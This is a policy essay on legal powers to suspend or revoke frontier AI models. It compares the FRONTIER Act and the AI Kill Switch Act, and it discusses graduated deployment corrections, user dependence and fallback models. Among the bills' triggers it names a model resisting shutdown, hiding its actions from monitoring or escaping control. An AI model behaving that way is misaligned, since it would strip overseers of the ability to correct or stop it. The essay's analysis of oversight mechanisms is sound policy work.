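Officials can sometimes justify a narrow response when they can't justify a full suspension. Suppose they estimate a 20% chance that a flaw will lead to a $1 billion cyberattack within 45 days, an expected loss of $200 million. If the model earns $25 billion a year, suspending it for those 45 days would stop about $3.1 billion of business. If its cyber functions account for $1 billion of that annual revenue, blocking only those functions would stop about $120 million. Revenue is a crude measure of the loss, since many customers would move to a rival, and an attack on hospitals could also kill people. But the difference is large enough that officials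 who want a full suspension should have to explain why a narrower order would not work.

O'Brien and colleagues also recommended that developers keep control over access, set up a team to plan corrections, and get business customers to agree in advance to possible corrections. Without such an agreement, a developer that cuts off a dangerous function may be breaking a contract.

Later work takes up parts of this plan. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) lists conditions for halting deployment as a feature of developers' safety policies. Companies promise to stop deploying a model if a dangerous ability emerges before they have the right protections, but they wrote these commitments themselves. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats China's registration and security assessment of generative AI models as a foundation for emergency preparedness. China requires both before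 release if a model could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

Xiyue (2026) argues in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early proposal on a discussion forum, that the priority in the first six hours is to preserve evidence before interpreting it. A developer that rushes to replace a faulty model could erase the records showing who had exploited it.

### The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

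The European Commission can already order a model off the market. In the United States, two House bills from July 2026 would create emergency powers over AI models. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. "Imminent" covers risks that are present or impending. The Secretary could limit the order to certain users, uses or channels, or make it apply only while a named safeguard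 is missing.

The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, before any technical assessment. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent, in which case the Secretary must explain that in writing. Every order must state its basis, the restrictions, the criteria for lifting them and any repair that would remove the danger.

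A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The order ends seven days after the ruling or on day 45, whichever comes first. A developer that requests a hearing on day one could therefore get a ruling by day 31, and the restrictions would end by day 38 unless the Secretary issues a final order.

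A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding on current facts for each renewal. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the stated criteria or the danger passes. If asked to lift an order, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Delay in this system works against the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and only after ruling on any hearing the developer has requested. If officials take too long, the restriction lapses. In the Makena case, by contrast, delay helped the company because the product stayed on sale in the meantime.

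The maximum fine for breaking an order is $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary maximum. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is only about 7% of a day's revenue. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation.

The high threshold leaves a gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that developers would have to report several kinds of incidents that harmed nobody, but that the government could act only on large events. For example, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, but the Secretary could restrict the model only if the theft created an imminent catastrophic risk. A conditional approval could fill this gap by setting lower thresholds in its terms. Another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects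 that the bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out.

The July version is still in a U.S. House committee. It is unclear whether Trahan's revised bill keeps the 45-day and 90-day limits. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. A supporter quoted in a press release from Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or gets out of control. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI models.

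The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the system down. It would apply to companies that sell access to a system developed with more than $100 million of computing and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that only publishes weights would not be covered, although officials could change the definition.

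When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase close to the term O'Brien and colleagues used. The options include slowing the model down, disabling an ability, and moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. After an emergency order, the developer would have to preserve the weights and usage records and, where feasible, warn users how the order may affect them.

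| | July FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Ground | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Notice beforehand | Yes, unless the danger is too close | None required |
| End date | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None |
| Review by the department | Hearing and ruling within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days |
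| If officials do not respond | The order lapses | The order stands |
| Court review | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Available from the start |
| Maximum fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could act only after a model resisted shutdown, hid its actions from monitoring, escaped control, or behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. They could not act on a warning alone, such as a finding by testers that a model could help a beginner build a weapon. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. TechRepublic calls the episode behind the bill a "testing scare", so officials might first have to argue over whether a similar breach counted.

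In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that a kill switch bill was also coming in the Senate, but that Congress had no timetable for voting on it or two rival AI bills.

### Speed against protection from abuse

An attack can spread in hours, so the government needs to be able to act before a hearing. But officials could abuse that power to move against a company they dislike. The FRONTIER Act addresses this risk mainly through deadlines and written reasons, and the Kill Switch Act mainly through early access to the courts.

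A serious weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that no one can bring an ordinary court challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary suspends a model for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, no court ever decides whether the order was justified. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this procedure they could have ended without a judge reviewing them. The hearing is a limited safeguard because the Secretary who issued the order also makes the ruling. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but if the Secretary issued one anyway, a court could not review it until a final order followed.

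The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days but publish only the final ones. Officials could reasonably withhold the details of a bypass that still works, but they could publish the type of danger, the restrictions and the planned end date.

The bill would also make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop officials from using other laws as a shortcut. But the June letter to Anthropic gave no grounds for its restriction, and an official who wanted to avoid the new procedure could cite a different danger, such as foreign access to technology.

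The law could also give companies too much protection. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

The best parts of the two July bills could be combined. Officials could restrict a model immediately in response to a credible risk, for up to 45 days, as under the FRONTIER Act. A court could then decide within a week or so whether the evidence was adequate and whether a narrower order would do, while the restriction stayed in force. Losing a week of sales to a false alarm would be tolerable, but a smaller developer might permanently lose its customers over 45 days.

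### How dependence builds

A regulator with the legal power to revoke an approval may still be reluctant to use it, and the number of users is only part of the reason. If twice as many people use a model, a shutdown causes about twice as much disruption, but any harm that grows with use also roughly doubles. The balance shifts against revocation when each customer relies on the model more heavily. A firm that adopted it last week can return to its old methods, but a year later it may have rebuilt its software around the model and no longer employ the people who did the work before.

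The evidence on sudden withdrawals is thin. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service in the country until April 28. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools for getting around internet blocks. In a later study of more than 36,000 programmers, they found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and few businesses had built it into their systems, so these results are weak evidence of how disruptive withdrawing a model would be today.

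Dependence can also be personal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had grown attached to the old model and protested, and OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days. The company removed it again in February 2026 despite further protests, this time with two weeks' notice. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

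Frequent upgrades could make approvals easier to revoke for AI models than for drugs. A patient may have no other treatment, as Makena's defenders argued, but a business that moves to a new model every few months already knows how to switch. Many businesses can also buy a similar model from another developer. The hardest cases will be customers that need an ability only one model has, and public services that cannot stop for even a day.

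The government may itself be one of the customers that depend on the model. Federal agencies were among the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back in June. Officials who use a model to defend their own networks have a reason to overlook its faults, so someone outside the agencies that use it should decide whether to revoke its approval.

### Making a model easier to take away

A tested fallback model is the most useful preparation for revoking an approval. The developer could send 1% of each large customer's requests to the fallback every month and record which tasks fail. The regulator should also check that the fallback does not rely on the same faulty safeguard as the model it replaces.

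Rivals may lack the capacity to serve a suspended model's users. Suppose the model handles 30% of all requests, and its competitors, which handle the other 70%, could each take on 10% more work. Together they could absorb only 7 of the 30 percentage points. But the suspended model's computers would be idle, so the developer could use them to run its previous model. This makes the older model the best fallback in most cases, unless the regulator no longer trusts the developer.

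Notice periods help when the harm develops slowly, such as users' growing dependence on a chatbot. The regulator could bar new customers immediately and give existing ones 60 days. If the problem is a way around the model's safeguards, notice would prompt attackers to exploit it before the deadline, and rivals could use the time to collect the model's answers for training. The approval should therefore set a long notice period for ordinary uses and allow the regulator to shut off the dangerous function without notice.

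The regulator can also limit critical uses while the approval is still provisional. A hospital or power company might have to run for a day without the model to show that it could cope with a suspension. The developer could write this requirement into its contracts, although it would have trouble checking what customers do with the model. The rule would make it harder for hospitals to use the model, and they are among the organisations that most need help finding flaws in their systems. It would therefore be better to limit running essential services through the model than to ban these organisations from using it.

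Finally, the approval can fix the triggers for each response before anyone depends on the model. Kestrel's terms might look like this:

| Trigger | Response | What customers use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new bypass unlocks the attack functions | Block that type of request within a day | Kestrel for everything else |
| More than 30 bypasses per million requests | No new customers, and lower limits for each user | Kestrel within the lower limits |
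| The repair fails its tests after 30 days | Suspend public access | The previous model, already tested as a fallback |
| A second repair fails after another 60 days | Revoke the approval | The previous model or a competitor's, with 60 days' help to move |

Fixed triggers make it easier for officials to resist pressure, because the officials are carrying out terms the developer accepted at the start. Since triggers can produce false alarms, the regulator should be able to postpone a response for up to 14 days, but only once for each trigger and only with published reasons. If the developer could not show within that time that the alarm was false, its customers would move to the fallback.
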